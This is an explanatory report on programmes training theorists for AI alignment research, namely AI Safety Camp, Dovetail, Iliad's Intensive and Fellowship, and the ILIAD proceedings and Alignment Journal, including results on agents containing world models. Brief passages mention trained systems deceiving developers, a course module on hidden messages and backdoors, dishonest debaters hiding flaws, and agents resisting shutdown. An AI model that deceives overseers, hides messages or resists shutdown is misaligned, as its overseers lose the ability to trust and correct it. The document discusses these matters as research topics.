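John Wentworth had asked whether a system that behaves like an agent must also be built like one. Altair (2024), in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, describes agent-like behaviour as steering the world towards a narrow target across a wide range of environments. Altair's agent structure has three parts: a model of the world, a planner that uses the model to predict the results of various actions, and a representation of values for picking the preferred outcome.

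*When does external behaviour imply internal structure*, another write-up from a camp project on the subject, illustrates the gap with the sequence 1, 11, 21, 1211, 111221. It's easy to see that the numbers grow and end in 1, but it takes longer to find the rule that generates them. Each number is the previous one read aloud, so 21 is read as "one 2, one 1" and the next number is 1211.

An obvious counterexample is a table that lists the right action for every possible series of observations. It could behave perfectly without modelling or planning anything. But even with only two possible observations at each step, the table would need more than a billion rows after 30 steps. Altair therefore proposed considering only systems with short descriptions. The minimum amount of agent structure in a system should increase as it runs for longer, performs closer to the ideal and has a shorter description.

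Altair did not even consider this a conjecture, because nobody had defined "structure" or said how to measure it. The team's seven members worked a few hours a week and spent most of that time learning the field's ideas. They surveyed related research and asked what it could mean for one thing to be a model of another. Altair would have been just as pleased with a disproof. Arguments that a trained system might deceive its developers often rely on informal claims about how many kinds of system would pass training, and a theorem either way would make those claims easier to check. In the closing talk, *What structure is and why it matters*, Altair also stressed that arguments about the danger of AI are mostly conceptual.

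### From the camp to Dovetail

One teammate was Alfred Harwood, who has a doctorate in physics from University College London. According to Dovetail's *Contributors* page, Harwood's interest in agent foundations dates from the January 2024 camp. Altair used the camp to try leading other people's research, and tried it again that autumn with pay. The advertisement, *Work with me on agent foundations*, drew 14 applications. Altair interviewed four people, accepted three and added one member of the camp team, apparently Harwood. The group later took the name Dovetail.

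A $60,000 grant from the Long-Term Future Fund covered the fellowship. By mid-February 2025, Dovetail had spent about $24,000 of it, paying the four fellows $25 an hour for about 240 hours each. Altair found that the fellows, too, had needed about three months to learn the background. They had written four explanations of existing research, two posts with small original results and two opinion posts, but no papers. Altair thought work in agent foundations took longer than three months to yield anything useful, and extended the fellowship by four months.

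These figures help explain why camp teams rarely prove theorems. A camp participant who works ten hours a week puts in only about half the hours that the first Dovetail fellows had spent, mostly on preparation. In that time, an experimental team can train a small model and report the results even if its hypothesis fails, but a theory team may still be choosing its definitions.

By 2025 Harwood was leading the group with Altair. Dovetail (2025) offered ten weeks of mathematical research at a rate of £36,000 a year, which some fellows might be able to extend to a full year. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, now provided the money. The group was open to anyone from enthusiastic undergraduates to postdocs who was ready for graduate-level mathematics. After two interviews, applicants received £200 to spend six to ten hours on a project proposal, which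 they discussed in a third interview. Paying applicants is kinder than setting an unpaid test, and the proposal shows whether they can choose a problem as well as solve one.

The 2026 round raised the rate to £62,400 a year, but Dovetail (2026) could no longer hire worldwide and admitted only UK residents, who all had to finish by mid-August. Oxford Mathematical Institute (2026) advertised the fellowship in its bulletin and said that applicants needed no earlier experience of AI safety, so Dovetail could reach mathematicians who did not read alignment forums.

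### What Dovetail proved

One project suggested to applicants in 2025 was to adapt a theorem by Richens and colleagues. Their paper *General agents contain world models* (2025) shows how an outsider could reconstruct an environment just by watching the choices of an agent that can achieve many goals there. Suppose the outsider wants to know how often a certain action moves the world from one state to another. The outsider gives the agent a choice of two goals, making the move happen at most k times in n attempts or more than k times, and the agent's first action reveals its choice. If the move succeeds 30% of the time and n is 100, a competent agent will choose "more than k" while k is small and switch when k is near 30. The switching point gives the probability, and the outsider can repeat the procedure for every other move.

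The original proof assumed that the agent never acts at random and can see the full state of the world. Santiago Cifuentes, a Dovetail fellow, removed both assumptions in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026). According to the paper, an agent that randomises must still favour the goal that is clearly easier, as long as it always achieves more than half the best possible success rate. The outsider can therefore look for the point where the agent's preference changes. The error still shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, though the estimates are worse than for an agent that does not randomise. Cifuentes also showed that a much smaller set of goals is enough for the reconstruction.

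Altair and Harwood worked with José Pedro Faustino, an undergraduate in São Paulo who had spoken at the first fellowship's closing event. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) considered an agent whose only goal is to collect as much reward as possible. The environment has n states, and the agent can take m actions in each. They found that an observer who knows nothing about the environment learns exactly n log₂ m bits about it from being told which policy is best.

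The proof takes two policies and, wherever they choose different actions, swaps the consequences of those actions. This turns every environment in which the first policy is best into one in which the second is best, without changing the volume of the set of environments. Each of the mⁿ policies is therefore best in an equal share of all possible environments, and ties are so rare that they don't affect the calculation. With 10 states and 4 actions there are 1,048,576 policies, so learning which one is best provides 20 bits of information.

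This only partly answers the question from the camp. Harwood and colleagues make no claim about how the agent stores the information, and a table with one action for each of the 10 states would contain the same 20 bits. Another fellow, Winter Cross, came closer to the original question in a talk, "Robust Finite Policies are Nontrivially Structured". Still, two years after a camp team had failed to find a theorem to prove, a group led by two of its members had several theorems. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026), by other researchers, cites Cifuentes's result and thanks Cifuentes for comments on a draft.

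Harwood also studied natural latents, a theory by Wentworth and David Lorell about the information that different parts of a system share. Harwood began the project with "Jeremy", apparently Jeremy Gillen, who had led the camp's 2023 theory team. They had planned to compete for a prize that Wentworth and Lorell were offering for a proof, but Wentworth and Lorell published their own proof just before the project started.

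### Arb Research's assessment of the camp

The camp's organisers commissioned Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* to find out how many people had become safety researchers because of the programme. It draws on a survey of participants from all the camps, which 24 of about 249 people answered, and a study of the careers of 101 people from the fourth, fifth and sixth camps.

Twenty-one of the 101 published on AI or AI safety for the first time after the camp. The assessors then removed those who already had research experience in AI or related fields, which left eight people (7.9% of the 101) whose careers had plausibly changed direction. In the survey, four of the 24 respondents called the camp pivotal to their start in alignment research, although the report later gives the number as five. If the camp changed no careers among the people who did not reply, those four would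 be 1.6% of all participants.

Arb Research estimated, with 70% confidence, that 5–10% of participants become new researchers. It assumed 100 participants a year and used the organisers' proposed budgets of $60,000 to $300,000. The cost per new researcher then ranges from $6,000 (the lowest budget and a 10% rate) to $60,000 (the highest budget and a 5% rate). The report's headline range of $12,000–30,000 comes from the other two combinations. For comparison, a year's grant for someone learning to do safety research cost the Long-Term Future Fund about $53,000.

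The true conversion rate could be anywhere from roughly 4% to 15%, allowing only for chance in a sample of eight cases among 101 people. The study also had no comparison group, so the assessors had to judge who would have entered the field anyway, and the camp deliberately admits people who are already interested. The cost estimate leaves out volunteers' time. If 100 people each work 130 hours and five to ten of them become researchers, that is 1,300 to 2,600 hours of unpaid work per new researcher.

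Arb Research disclosed that its two directors had attended the camp, and that they and the current organisers could comment on the report before publication. One of these directors, Gavin Leech, was also Arb's example of a typical researcher produced by the camp. The lead assessor, Sam Holton, worked independently and had expected to find almost no real career changes, so the conclusion did not simply confirm his expectation.

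One reader objected that the camps had differed too much in format, leadership and participants to be evaluated as a single programme. Holton replied that this was why he relied mainly on the fourth to sixth camps, which were all online. In another discussion, a reader objected to his estimate that the camp produced 333 years of quality-adjusted research per million dollars. Holton then discounted future years more heavily and counted only half the participants as scientists, which reduced the estimate to about 75.

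The assessment does not separate theory projects from the rest, and its method probably undercounts theorists. It was designed to identify people who went on to do other research, so it excludes publications that continue a participant's camp project. It would therefore miss a theorist who spent years on the same question, possibly including members of the fourth camp's goal-directedness team. Harwood attended too late to be in the sample. At Arb's rate, a team of six would yield an average of 0.3 to 0.6 new researchers. Altair's team yielded at least one, but one team is too few to show that theory projects do better than others.

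### Reading groups, seminars and self-study

The difficulty of infra-Bayesianism, the theory behind Kosoy's worst-case approach, shows why people might want to study theory in a group. The introductory posts on LessWrong's *Infra-Bayesianism* page date from August 2020. Two years later Alex Appel, who developed the theory with Kosoy and writes as Diffractor, was still hearing that the work was "formidable". *Infra-Exercises, Part 1* (Diffractor, Parker and Garrod, 2022) offered problems for readers who wanted to become good enough to develop their own proofs. *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* is a gentler introduction because it explains ordinary reinforcement learning theory before generalising it.

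The meetings were more casual than the written material. *Infra-Bayesianism with Vanessa Kosoy* was a Sunday session with half an hour for listening to a podcast interview or reading its transcript, followed by 90 minutes of discussion. That is long enough to find out whether the subject is appealing, but not to learn how to prove anything in it. An online course in learning theory was more demanding, with a selected cohort and homework.

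Daniel Murfet, who later worked at Timaeus, ran an online seminar on singular learning theory at metauni, a community that meets inside the game platform Roblox. The first Dovetail fellows arranged their own calls to go through papers and books, including a singular learning theory textbook and Wentworth's posts on natural latents. Altair found these calls one of the best parts of the fellowship. Like the MIRIx groups before them, the fellows had their own research problems, which gave them a reason to finish the difficult chapters.

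Dovetail's closing talks are open to everyone. The first cohort presented its work in early 2025 at an online event that Dovetail described as informal and open to questions. The next cohort gave its talks one at a time, because there were too many for a single day and the fellowships ended on different dates. Dovetail scheduled five between 31 January and 17 February 2026, including Cifuentes's talk on world models and an introduction to computational mechanics. As at PIBBSS's online symposium, people could question the speakers without paying to travel.

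### What remote work does badly

It is harder to hold people's attention in online programmes. Even though Dovetail's first fellows were paid, they worked fewer hours in total than Altair had planned for. Volunteers who are also working or studying for a degree have less reason to continue when a project becomes difficult. If two people leave a team of six, the team loses a third of its labour.

Supervision was a problem too. Altair let each of the first four fellows choose the project that interested them most, and they chose four different ones. As a result, they collaborated less, and Altair could not keep up with the technical details of every project. The weekly group meetings were mostly short progress reports, and Altair later wished the fellows had given one another proper presentations after the first few weeks.

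Encouragement may also be weaker online. One former camp participant commented on Arb's report that the main benefit had been a "hero licence", a feeling of permission to attempt important work, and guessed that this works 20 times better in person. Perhaps a quarter of that participant's cohort had needed it. Another commenter did get enough from an online camp to continue. After four months working on a project and its background, this person attended two rounds of MATS and then became an independent researcher.

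Dovetail's later fellowships have more frequent contact, with two to five meetings a week, especially at the beginning, and individual calls with the leads. Fellows must also produce a write-up at the end, even if they have proved nothing. Dovetail now expects the background to take about six of the ten weeks, which leaves four for research.

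## What do Iliad's courses and fellowships teach, and whom do they admit?

Since spring 2026, Iliad, the organisation behind the ILIAD conferences, has run separate programmes for learning the background and doing research, whereas Dovetail's fellows do both in the same ten weeks. Its Intensive is a full-time course of about a month, and its Fellowship gives mathematicians about three months of research with a mentor. Both grew out of a six-week residency that Iliad and PIBBSS organised in London.

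### From the residency to two programmes

Iliad and PIBBSS scheduled the residency, a pilot, for 5 January to 13 February 2026 at the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA). They offered residents $6,000 to $15,000, depending on seniority, and let exceptional applicants work remotely so they could keep an academic job. PIBBSS published the call for applications in autumn 2025, mainly seeking doctoral and postdoctoral researchers in mathematics, theoretical physics and theoretical computer science. Each resident would work with a mentor on a problem close to their existing research and finish with a research proposal. Iliad would then help them apply for another 6 to 24 months of funding from organisations such as Open Philanthropy and the UK's AI Security Institute. This help may have mattered as much as the residency itself, because few employers hire theorists.

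The call listed 35 possible topics and marked 20 as better developed. These included almost all the topics on learning and prediction but only two of about a dozen on agents. Embedded agency and decision theory, which had been central to MIRI's programme, were not marked. A resident who chose agent foundations would therefore have had to work out much of the direction themselves.

In early 2026 Iliad replaced the residency with a teaching programme, the Intensive, and a research programme, the Fellowship. Doing well in the Intensive can lead to a place in the next Fellowship. The table gives the planned dates.

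| Programme | Dates | Place |
|---|---|---|
| First Intensive | April 2026 | London |
| Summer Fellowship | June–August 2026 | London |
| June Intensive | 6 June–3 July 2026 | London |
| August Intensive | 10–28 August 2026 | Berkeley |
| September Intensive | 7 September–2 October 2026 | London |
| Autumn Fellowship | 7 September–4 December 2026 | London |
| October Intensive | 5–30 October 2026 | Berkeley |
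| October Fellowship | 11 weeks from 5 October 2026 | London or San Francisco Bay Area |
| November Intensive | 2–27 November 2026 | London |
| November Fellowship | 2 November 2026–5 February 2027 | London or San Francisco Bay Area |
| December Fellowship | 1 December 2026–5 March 2027 | London or San Francisco Bay Area |

Participants in the Intensive receive $5,000 for travel and housing, and autumn Fellows receive $6,000 a month. The August course lasted three weeks and began right after the third ILIAD conference at the same venue, so people could attend both on one trip. In London, autumn Fellows could drop in on the September course's lectures.

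### A month of full days

The standard Intensive runs from 10am to 6pm, five days a week, for four weeks. Iliad counts about 6.5 hours of learning a day, close to the limit of what most people can concentrate on. That makes 130 hours in a month, as much as AI Safety Camp expects of a volunteer over an entire project. Each day covers one module, and the 20 modules of April 2026 fell into five clusters:

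| Cluster | Days | Subjects in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 3 | The alignment problem, current practice, the research field |
| Learning | 5 | Deep learning, singular learning theory, training dynamics, tracing behaviour to training data |
| Interpretability | 4 | Machine-learning engineering, reverse-engineering networks, belief states, natural latents |
| Agency | 5 | Reinforcement learning, idealised agency, agent foundations, reward learning, world models |
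| Safety guarantees and their limits | 3 | Debate, hidden messages and backdoors, worst-case proofs about networks |

The organisers had no fixed daily timetable. They tried lectures, reading, discussions, coding and mathematical exercises, and found that participants liked exercises, coding and a mixture of activities. On the reinforcement learning day, participants could either write Python programs from ARENA, a course for alignment engineers, or work through a sheet of proofs.

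About 20 people helped to develop the materials. Lang, Udell and Gietelink Oldenziel (2026) released them on 11 May in *The Iliad Intensive Course Materials* so that others could study on their own and suggest improvements. Dovetail has since put the notes on the reading list for its own fellowship.

Many modules pair a theorem with the reason it may fail in practice. The module on reward learning, for example, covers when an AI system can work out what people want from their choices between two examples of behaviour. This is possible if people are "Boltzmann rational", meaning they choose the better option more often the larger its advantage, following an exact formula. If option A is worth one unit more than B, they choose A about 73% of the time, so an observer who sees 73% can infer the difference. Real people depart from the formula, especially when the behaviour is too complex for them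 to judge.

The debate module includes a proof that a judge with limited time, listening to two ideal debaters, can settle any question that a computer could answer with a reasonable amount of memory, even if the computation would take too long to check directly. Participants then study "obfuscated arguments", in which a dishonest debater hides a flaw that the honest one cannot find. In the module on hidden messages, they prove that two parties who want to conceal a message perfectly must share at least as much secret randomness as the message contains.

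Natural latents are an attempt to define concepts that different minds would share. Suppose someone flips a biased coin 2,000 times and splits the results into two halves. Once an observer knows the bias, one half gives no more information about the other (the notes call this mediation). Either half is also enough to estimate the bias closely (redundancy). A quantity that meets both conditions is a natural latent. Participants study theorems on when two agents who model the same world will find latents that translate into each other. These theorems matter for alignment because people describe their values in terms of things like health or friendship, and an AI system can pursue these only if it has corresponding concepts.

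### A day on AIXI

The module on idealised agency is the best example of what mathematicians have to do in the course. Its first half is a series of exercises on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's ideal learning agent, which also featured in the Sydney lectures.

An environment ν assigns a probability to each observation and reward, given the history and the agent's latest action. The agent begins with a countable set of environments and a weight w(ν) for each. Its forecast is the weighted average ξ = Σ w(ν)ν. The value of a policy is its expected future reward, discounted according to when the reward arrives. Leike (2015), in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, defines AIXI as the agent that maximises this value under ξ when w(ν) = 2^−K(ν), where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest description of ν.

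Participants first prove that an optimal policy exists. They then prove that the agent's forecasts converge to the truth for the actions it takes, and that a deterministic environment can surprise AIXI only a limited number of times. For example, if the true environment is deterministic and takes 20 bits to describe, its weight is 2^−20, or about one in a million. It predicts everything that happens with certainty, so the probability that ξ assigns to the whole history never falls below 2^−20. Each time something happens to which AIXI gave a probability below 50%, the probability of the history more than halves. Such surprises can therefore occur fewer than 20 times, however long AIXI runs.

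Good predictions do not guarantee good decisions. Suppose an agent must choose between two doors, one leading to a lifetime of reward and the other to a lifetime without any, and cannot go back. If it picks the wrong door, it may go on to predict its future perfectly and still get no reward. No policy can do well both when the left door is the good one and when the right door is. The main theorem, called the self-optimising property, therefore requires that some policy eventually does almost as well as possible in every environment in the set, even if it takes over from AIXI partway through.

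The proof uses a policy's shortfall in an environment, which is the gap between the best achievable value there and the value the policy gets. AIXI maximises average value across environments, weighted by its current beliefs, so its average shortfall is no larger than any other policy's. If some other policy's average shortfall tends to zero, AIXI's must as well. Shortfalls are never negative, so they cannot cancel out, and the true environment's weight stays above zero. AIXI's shortfall there must therefore also tend to zero.

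Without the condition, AIXI can fail even when other agents can learn. If its starting weights make every unfamiliar action look disastrous, it may never try one and so never discover that it was wrong. Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks one hypothesis at random according to its beliefs and acts on it for a while, explores enough to avoid this problem.

In the second half of the day, participants study when numbers can represent an agent's preferences. They cover which axioms are necessary and sufficient for an agent to count as maximising a utility function, then expected utility, and finally expected discounted reward. They also examine what changes when they drop an axiom.

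### Complaints and a dispute over coherence

Participants in the April course generally liked and recommended it, but Iliad reported that its teaching had sometimes fallen short of its standards and that not everyone was convinced by the choice of topics. The teaching was probably uneven because the course covered a new subject each day, using materials from many people. The breadth is also harder to justify for participants who already know which strand they want to work on, since only one or two days may be directly relevant to it.

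One reader of the notes objected to a passage on coherence arguments. The passage describes an agent that prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. If the agent holds C, it will pay a little to swap it for B, then pay again for A, and again for C, which leaves it where it began but with less money. The notes conclude that any agent that reliably avoids such losses must behave as if it had consistent preferences that a utility function can represent.

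The example rules out circular preferences, but a utility function also requires completeness, meaning that for any two options the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. Suppose an agent has no preference between two paintings, and still has none when $1 is added to the first. It isn't indifferent between them, because then the extra dollar would make it prefer the first. A trader might get it to swap the first painting and the dollar for the second painting, and then the second for the first alone, leaving it $1 poorer. But the agent can avoid such sure losses, without having complete preferences, by never accepting something worse than an option it has already given up.

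The objector had written an earlier post on the subject and was surprised that the notes made the claim without mentioning it. They thought the controversy over that post had mostly ended in its favour. They added that Vanessa Kosoy had called the version in the notes a "weak man", meaning a weaker form of the argument than its best defenders would use.

In a reply on the same page, another commenter accepted the point but thought people find the conclusion compelling for a different reason. In many real tasks, the measure of success is already complete. A company prefers more profit to less, and some charitable funders try to maximise expected impact per dollar. The commenter asked how an agent with incomplete preferences would do such tasks well while still letting people shut it down. Some researchers hope to use incomplete preferences to make agents safe, by giving them no preference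 about how long they run and so no reason to resist being switched off.

The objector is right about the theorem. The reply gives a practical reason to expect developers to build agents with complete preferences, but it relies on a claim about what people want from AI systems and doesn't prove anything about all agents. The module on idealised agency separates these questions, so a participant who did its exercises carefully should be able to notice the gap.

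### Mathematical strength without a degree requirement

Iliad selected applicants to its autumn programmes on "estimated mathematical strength". For the Intensive, this usually means a degree in mathematics, physics or theoretical computer science, though the organisers also consider research experience, general competence and motivation. The Fellowship is for people who have a doctorate in one of these subjects or could be doing one. *Iliad Fellowships in Applied Mathematics for AI Safety* (Ogar, 2026) likewise lists "equivalent research experience" as an alternative to a doctorate.

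The first Intensive was fairly easy to get into, with 16 participants from 40 applicants (40%), a far larger share than MATS accepts. An organiser told one person with undergraduate calculus and probability, and self-taught linear algebra and real analysis, that they would probably have got into the April cohort. A college student with no research experience or job history was told to list any technical books they had read.

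Iliad gave no similar figures when it announced its later programmes. Organisers said applications and places were both growing quickly, cohorts might reach 30, and the Intensive seemed to be getting more competitive. The Fellowship was already hard to get into without substantial mathematical research or a strong performance in the Intensive. Even if each of the six Intensives in 2026 were only as large as the first, together they would train 96 people, nearly three times the capacity of the Agent Foundations meeting in Pittsburgh.

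Although tuition is free, participants must be in London or Berkeley for several weeks. Iliad could offer foreign applicants letters of invitation but not visas.

### Three more cohorts because "timelines are short"

Before the autumn Fellowship began, Iliad announced three more cohorts, starting in October, November and December. Iliad argued that very powerful AI might arrive soon, so the field should bring people in as early as possible. It also cited the number and quality of its applicants. Anyone could apply to all three cohorts with one form that took about ten minutes.

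The person who posted the announcement, under the name self embedded agent, wrote in another post that the world was plausibly on track for superintelligence by Christmas 2026 if companies kept racing. On that forecast, the November and December Fellows would finish too late, in February and March 2027, and those who completed a research proposal would still need months or years to carry it out. The expansion makes more sense if powerful AI is a few years away, which is soon enough for a delay to do harm but leaves the Fellows time to use what they learn.

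The new cohorts also increase the demand for supervision. According to the published dates, four Fellowship cohorts would overlap in the first days of December. Like MATS, Iliad depends on a small group of mentors, and each additional Fellow leaves them less time for their own research.

### Why train mathematicians when AI proves theorems?

AI systems now prove major open theorems, and many mathematicians are reconsidering their careers. Jacob Tsimerman received a Fields Medal in July 2026 and announced at a press conference that he was joining OpenAI's safety team. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* reports that he expects AI to become "robustly superhuman" very soon at what professional mathematicians currently do. He still wants to steer as many people as he can into AI safety.

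One reason to recruit mathematicians is their influence. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) reports an argument by Xiaoyu He, who notes that AI companies hire heavily from universities and that many unsolved problems in AI safety are substantially mathematical. A mathematician who understands the risks may therefore affect both the research and the choices of colleagues and students.

Another reason is that a proof is only as useful as the statement it proves. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, imagines an AI tool for proving inequalities that returns a correct, computer-checked proof of a weaker statement than the mathematician intended. The proof checker cannot detect this because the mistake is in the definition of what the tool should do. Levine invites mathematicians to work on such definitions and on ways to measure whether an AI system meets them. Bessis, in *The fall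 of the theorem economy*, describes a similar experience in pure mathematics, where the hard part of one of his theorems was finding the right concepts. Once he had found them, the theorem was straightforward to state and prove.

People may not keep this advantage for long. Windows on Theory's *Math after AI* (2026) warns that anyone who hopes AI is inherently incapable of posing problems or building theories will be disappointed. Levine's project supports the warning. While he was writing the invitation, Claude and GPT generated more than 100 pages of open problems in eight research agendas, which he released for mathematicians to work on.

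Even if AI systems propose the definitions, someone has to decide whether a definition captures what people want. Leaving that decision to an AI system would assume it already has the aims the research is meant to secure. This is a better argument for training human theorists than their skill at proofs, but the decision takes philosophical judgement as well as mathematical ability. Iliad's selection criterion emphasises mathematical ability, where AI is overtaking people fastest. When one applicant asked whether a physics degree and some proof-based courses would be enough, an organiser said yes and added that "Claude can fill in the rest".

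The online discussion *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* raises further doubts. Its author, a mathematician, had seen senior colleagues leave for AI companies without having thought about catastrophic risks. The author mainly wanted to dissuade people from speeding up AI, and recruiting them to alignment was a stretch goal. The author had persuaded about 20 acquaintances in personal conversations to put the risk of catastrophe above 5%, but found this approach hard to extend to strangers.

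Some commenters doubted that newcomers could help. One thought people could not feasibly be directed to the parts of alignment that matter, because few are willing to live with an unresolved question for years, and would rather see mathematicians work on increasing human intelligence. Another thought that many problems in agent foundations were either badly defined or too hard. General questions about what programs will do are often intractable, and researchers studying logical counterfactuals must first decide what properties these should have. A working mathematician who had tried some of the problems agreed.

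There may also be too few positions for people who are ready to start. A mathematical physicist who was leaving a postdoc for AI safety reported that the learning theory team at Resolution, a new research organisation, had stopped taking applications because it had too many. Training more people will not help much if they then wait for the same few jobs. Iliad's offer to help with funding proposals partly addresses this shortage, provided that funders have the money and can judge the proposals.

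These objections apply more strongly to the Fellowship than to the Intensive. The Intensive lasts a month, which is little time to spend finding out whether one can contribute, and a mathematician who decides against alignment research still leaves with a better understanding of the risks. The Fellowship has to produce research, or at least proposals that other people will fund.

### The first Fellows

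The summer Fellows were due to finish in August 2026 and the autumn Fellows on 4 December, while the November and December cohorts continue into 2027. When Iliad announced the later cohorts, it cited no papers, grants or new research groups from the residency or the summer Fellowship, and it did not name the summer Fellows' projects. The list of topics from the residency is therefore still the best guide to what Fellows may be working on.

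This silence is not evidence of failure, since Dovetail's main theorems came only after its first fellowship, and grant applications can take months. A fair early test would be how many residents and summer Fellows have obtained the 6 to 24 months of funding that the residency aimed for, and how many are still working on alignment when that funding ends. Iliad may soon have someone responsible for finding this out, as it advertised in September for a research manager whose duties include evaluating the Fellowship, according to Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board*.

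## Did the gatherings give theorists peer review and a place to publish?

Funders can judge a Fellow's proposal more easily if specialists have already reviewed the Fellow's earlier work, but theorists have had few places to get their work reviewed. ILIAD's organisers tried to provide one by publishing proceedings of their first two conferences. In 2026, people from the same circle launched a peer-reviewed journal, which opened for submissions in October.

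### Forums against journals

When the Alignment Forum launched in 2018, its founders said that two decades earlier they might have put their effort into a journal or conference, but they thought an online forum could now offer much faster and more comprehensive peer review. A forum post appears at once, its author can correct it later, and the people most interested in it can reply within hours.

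This system's weakness is that nobody has to reply. Readers examine the most popular posts closely, but a long proof by an unknown author may get no scrutiny. A journal editor can ask a specialist to read a paper that others would skip. Reviewers can also make an author compare the work with earlier literature, which forum readers seldom insist on.

According to ILIAD's organisers, some academics thought alignment researchers reinvented known results, neglected earlier work and avoided their strongest critics. Some alignment researchers, in turn, thought academics were slow, preferred incremental work to hard problems and were reluctant to criticise misleading work in public. The organisers saw substantial truth in many of these complaints and wanted a venue that combined the strengths of both communities.

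Abstract work also fits poorly into existing venues. Machine-learning conferences favour near-term questions that experiments can settle, and their reviewers are often rushed. Traditional mathematics or philosophy journals may accept theory, but their editors often don't know the problems that motivate it. In an earlier forum discussion, one commenter was suspicious of creating a separate journal and preferred to concentrate on existing institutions. That would save much work, and an established journal counts for more in an academic career. But such a journal is little help with a paper on logical counterfactuals if none of its editors knows whom to ask for a review.

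### Nine papers in eight months

The first *Proceedings of ILIAD* contained nine workshop papers from the 2024 conference. The organisers released them more than eight months after the event, a delay they called "silly". They thought the process should take two months at most.

The organisers randomly assigned each submitter two papers to review. The conference had five tracks, so if the submissions were spread evenly, only about one review in five would have come from someone in the same track. A reviewer from another track can point out an unclear explanation but probably won't know whether a theorem is already in the literature, so the reviews were poorly suited to answering the academics' main complaint. The organisers also found it hard to apply a consistent standard, and the work was a burden because it was nobody's main job.

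The organisers had been most unsure whether enough people would submit papers. Enough did, and the organisers judged the overall quality to be good. The experiment therefore showed that theorists had papers to publish, but not that ILIAD could find competent reviewers for them.

### Paid reviews and a second abstract

The organisers of ODYSSEY, the 2025 conference, set a submission deadline of 25 June, exactly two months before it opened. They planned to post submissions publicly during review so that anyone could send the editor an unsolicited report. Discussion between authors and reviewers would stay confidential to encourage honesty. Authors could submit in any format and publish the same work elsewhere.

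Reviewers earned about $200 for a useful review and about $400 for an excellent one, whether or not it was favourable. One reviewer of each accepted paper could earn another $100 by writing a "reviewer abstract", to appear beside the author's own. The organisers reasoned that specialists spend hours on a paper, yet readers usually learn only that it was accepted. The instructions asked for 150 to 500 words on the paper's contents, weaknesses and relation to earlier work. Reviewers had to describe any fault specifically, not just call something weak.

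The organisers expected around 25 submissions. In *An Alignment Journal* (April 2026), Riedel, MacKinlay and colleagues reported on the payments and reviewer abstracts but did not give the number of papers submitted or accepted. Papers averaged about 2.5 reviews and cost roughly $850 each. They saw very little of the conflict they had feared between authors and reviewers.

Reviewers sent their first reports promptly but were slower to answer authors after the conference. The conference began two months after the deadline, so the review of at least some papers took longer than the target. The offer of payment may have sped up the first reports, but so may the approaching conference, and the organisers could not separate the two effects. By April 2026, more than seven months after the conference, the organisers had not paid the reviewers.

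### What ODYSSEY published

In *Communication & Trust*, Abram Demski asks when an agent that follows updateless decision theory will trust its later self enough not to rewrite itself. Earlier proofs relied on strong assumptions.

No decision theory can pass this test in every situation, because someone could fine all agents that use it. Demski therefore defines a class of fair problems, in which only an agent's decisions affect how well it does. In certain fair problems, an updateless agent that trusts itself to follow its own advice never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. Another theorem gives conditions under which this trust is self-fulfilling, and therefore justified. The agent can pass messages between its earlier and later selves, so it can influence its later choices without changing its code.

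Daniel Herrmann, who had led the agent foundations track at the first ILIAD, signed the reviewer abstract. He warned that the formalism is dense, that the theorems still need strong assumptions, and that readers looking for new mathematics may find the proofs anticlimactic. He thought the main contribution was the clearer concept of a fair problem. He also noted that the framework suits updateless theories better than their rivals, which limits its use for deciding between them. A physicist at ILIAD could read this abstract in a few minutes and decide whether the paper was worth a week's study.

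John Dunbar and Scott Aaronson, a complexity theorist at the University of Texas at Austin, studied very wide neural networks with random parameters. They proved that such a network gives nearly independent outputs for different inputs exactly when its activation function, the function each neuron applies, is nonlinear and averages zero over normally distributed inputs. ReLU, a common activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero, doesn't meet the second condition because it averages about 0.40, but subtracting that average from its output fixes the problem.

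They wanted such networks as a test case for a conjecture by the Alignment Research Center about the limits of interpretability. If a network has ten outputs, each as likely to be negative as positive, about one input in 1,024 should make all ten negative by chance. If none of the network's million possible inputs does this, chance is a very poor explanation, and the conjecture is roughly that some short structural reason must exist. An anonymous reviewer called the result on random networks a fairly straightforward but useful extension of known work. This supplied the comparison with earlier literature that academics had found missing.

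A third paper, by Aryeh Brill, models how general abilities might appear suddenly as an AI system grows. Its reviewer, Rif A. Saurous, pointed out that the paper does not explain why the abilities appear so abruptly. Riedel and colleagues chose these three abstracts to show the value of the format, so the others may be less informative.

### From proceedings to the Alignment Journal

Riedel, a senior research scientist at NTT Research, and Dan MacKinlay, a former research scientist at Australia's national science agency, are the managing editors of the new journal. They preferred a journal to another conference because authors would not have to wait for a yearly deadline and editors could look for reviewers beyond the people who had submitted papers. Principles of Intelligence is the journal's legal home for now, and Iliad helps with operations. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund paid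 for the first year, with additional support from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and NTT Research.

The Alignment Journal has eight senior editors, who make the scholarly decisions, and seven advisers, who offer guidance but don't normally handle papers. Two of the editors, Vanessa Kosoy and Daniel Murfet, specialise in the learning-theoretic agenda and singular learning theory respectively, so they can find suitable reviewers for papers in those fields. The other editors are Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Jan Kulveit, Seth Lazar, Tim Rudner, Andrew Saxe and Benjamin Van Roy. None of the eight came from the agent foundations team that left MIRI in 2024.

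The advisers are Aaronson, Paul Christiano, Vince Conitzer, Marcus Hutter, Geoffrey Irving, Victoria Krakovna and Jacob Tsimerman. Christiano, Hutter, Kosoy and Murfet had each taken part in MIRI's workshops or the Sydney programme.

The editors want claims whose importance doesn't depend on any particular model, dataset or benchmark. These can be theorems, formal frameworks or conceptual arguments precise enough to be shown wrong. They also welcome negative results, including failed attempts to formalise an idea, if the author can explain why the attempt failed. Publishing these results could keep isolated theorists from repeating one another's mistakes.

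An accepted paper must be correct, offer insight into intelligent systems, and be the most valuable thing for at least some alignment researchers to read now. It does not have to be new in the strict academic sense, so a good synthesis can qualify. The editors reject without review benchmark papers, interpretability findings that lack a formal claim, and agenda essays that lack a strong technical or conceptual contribution.

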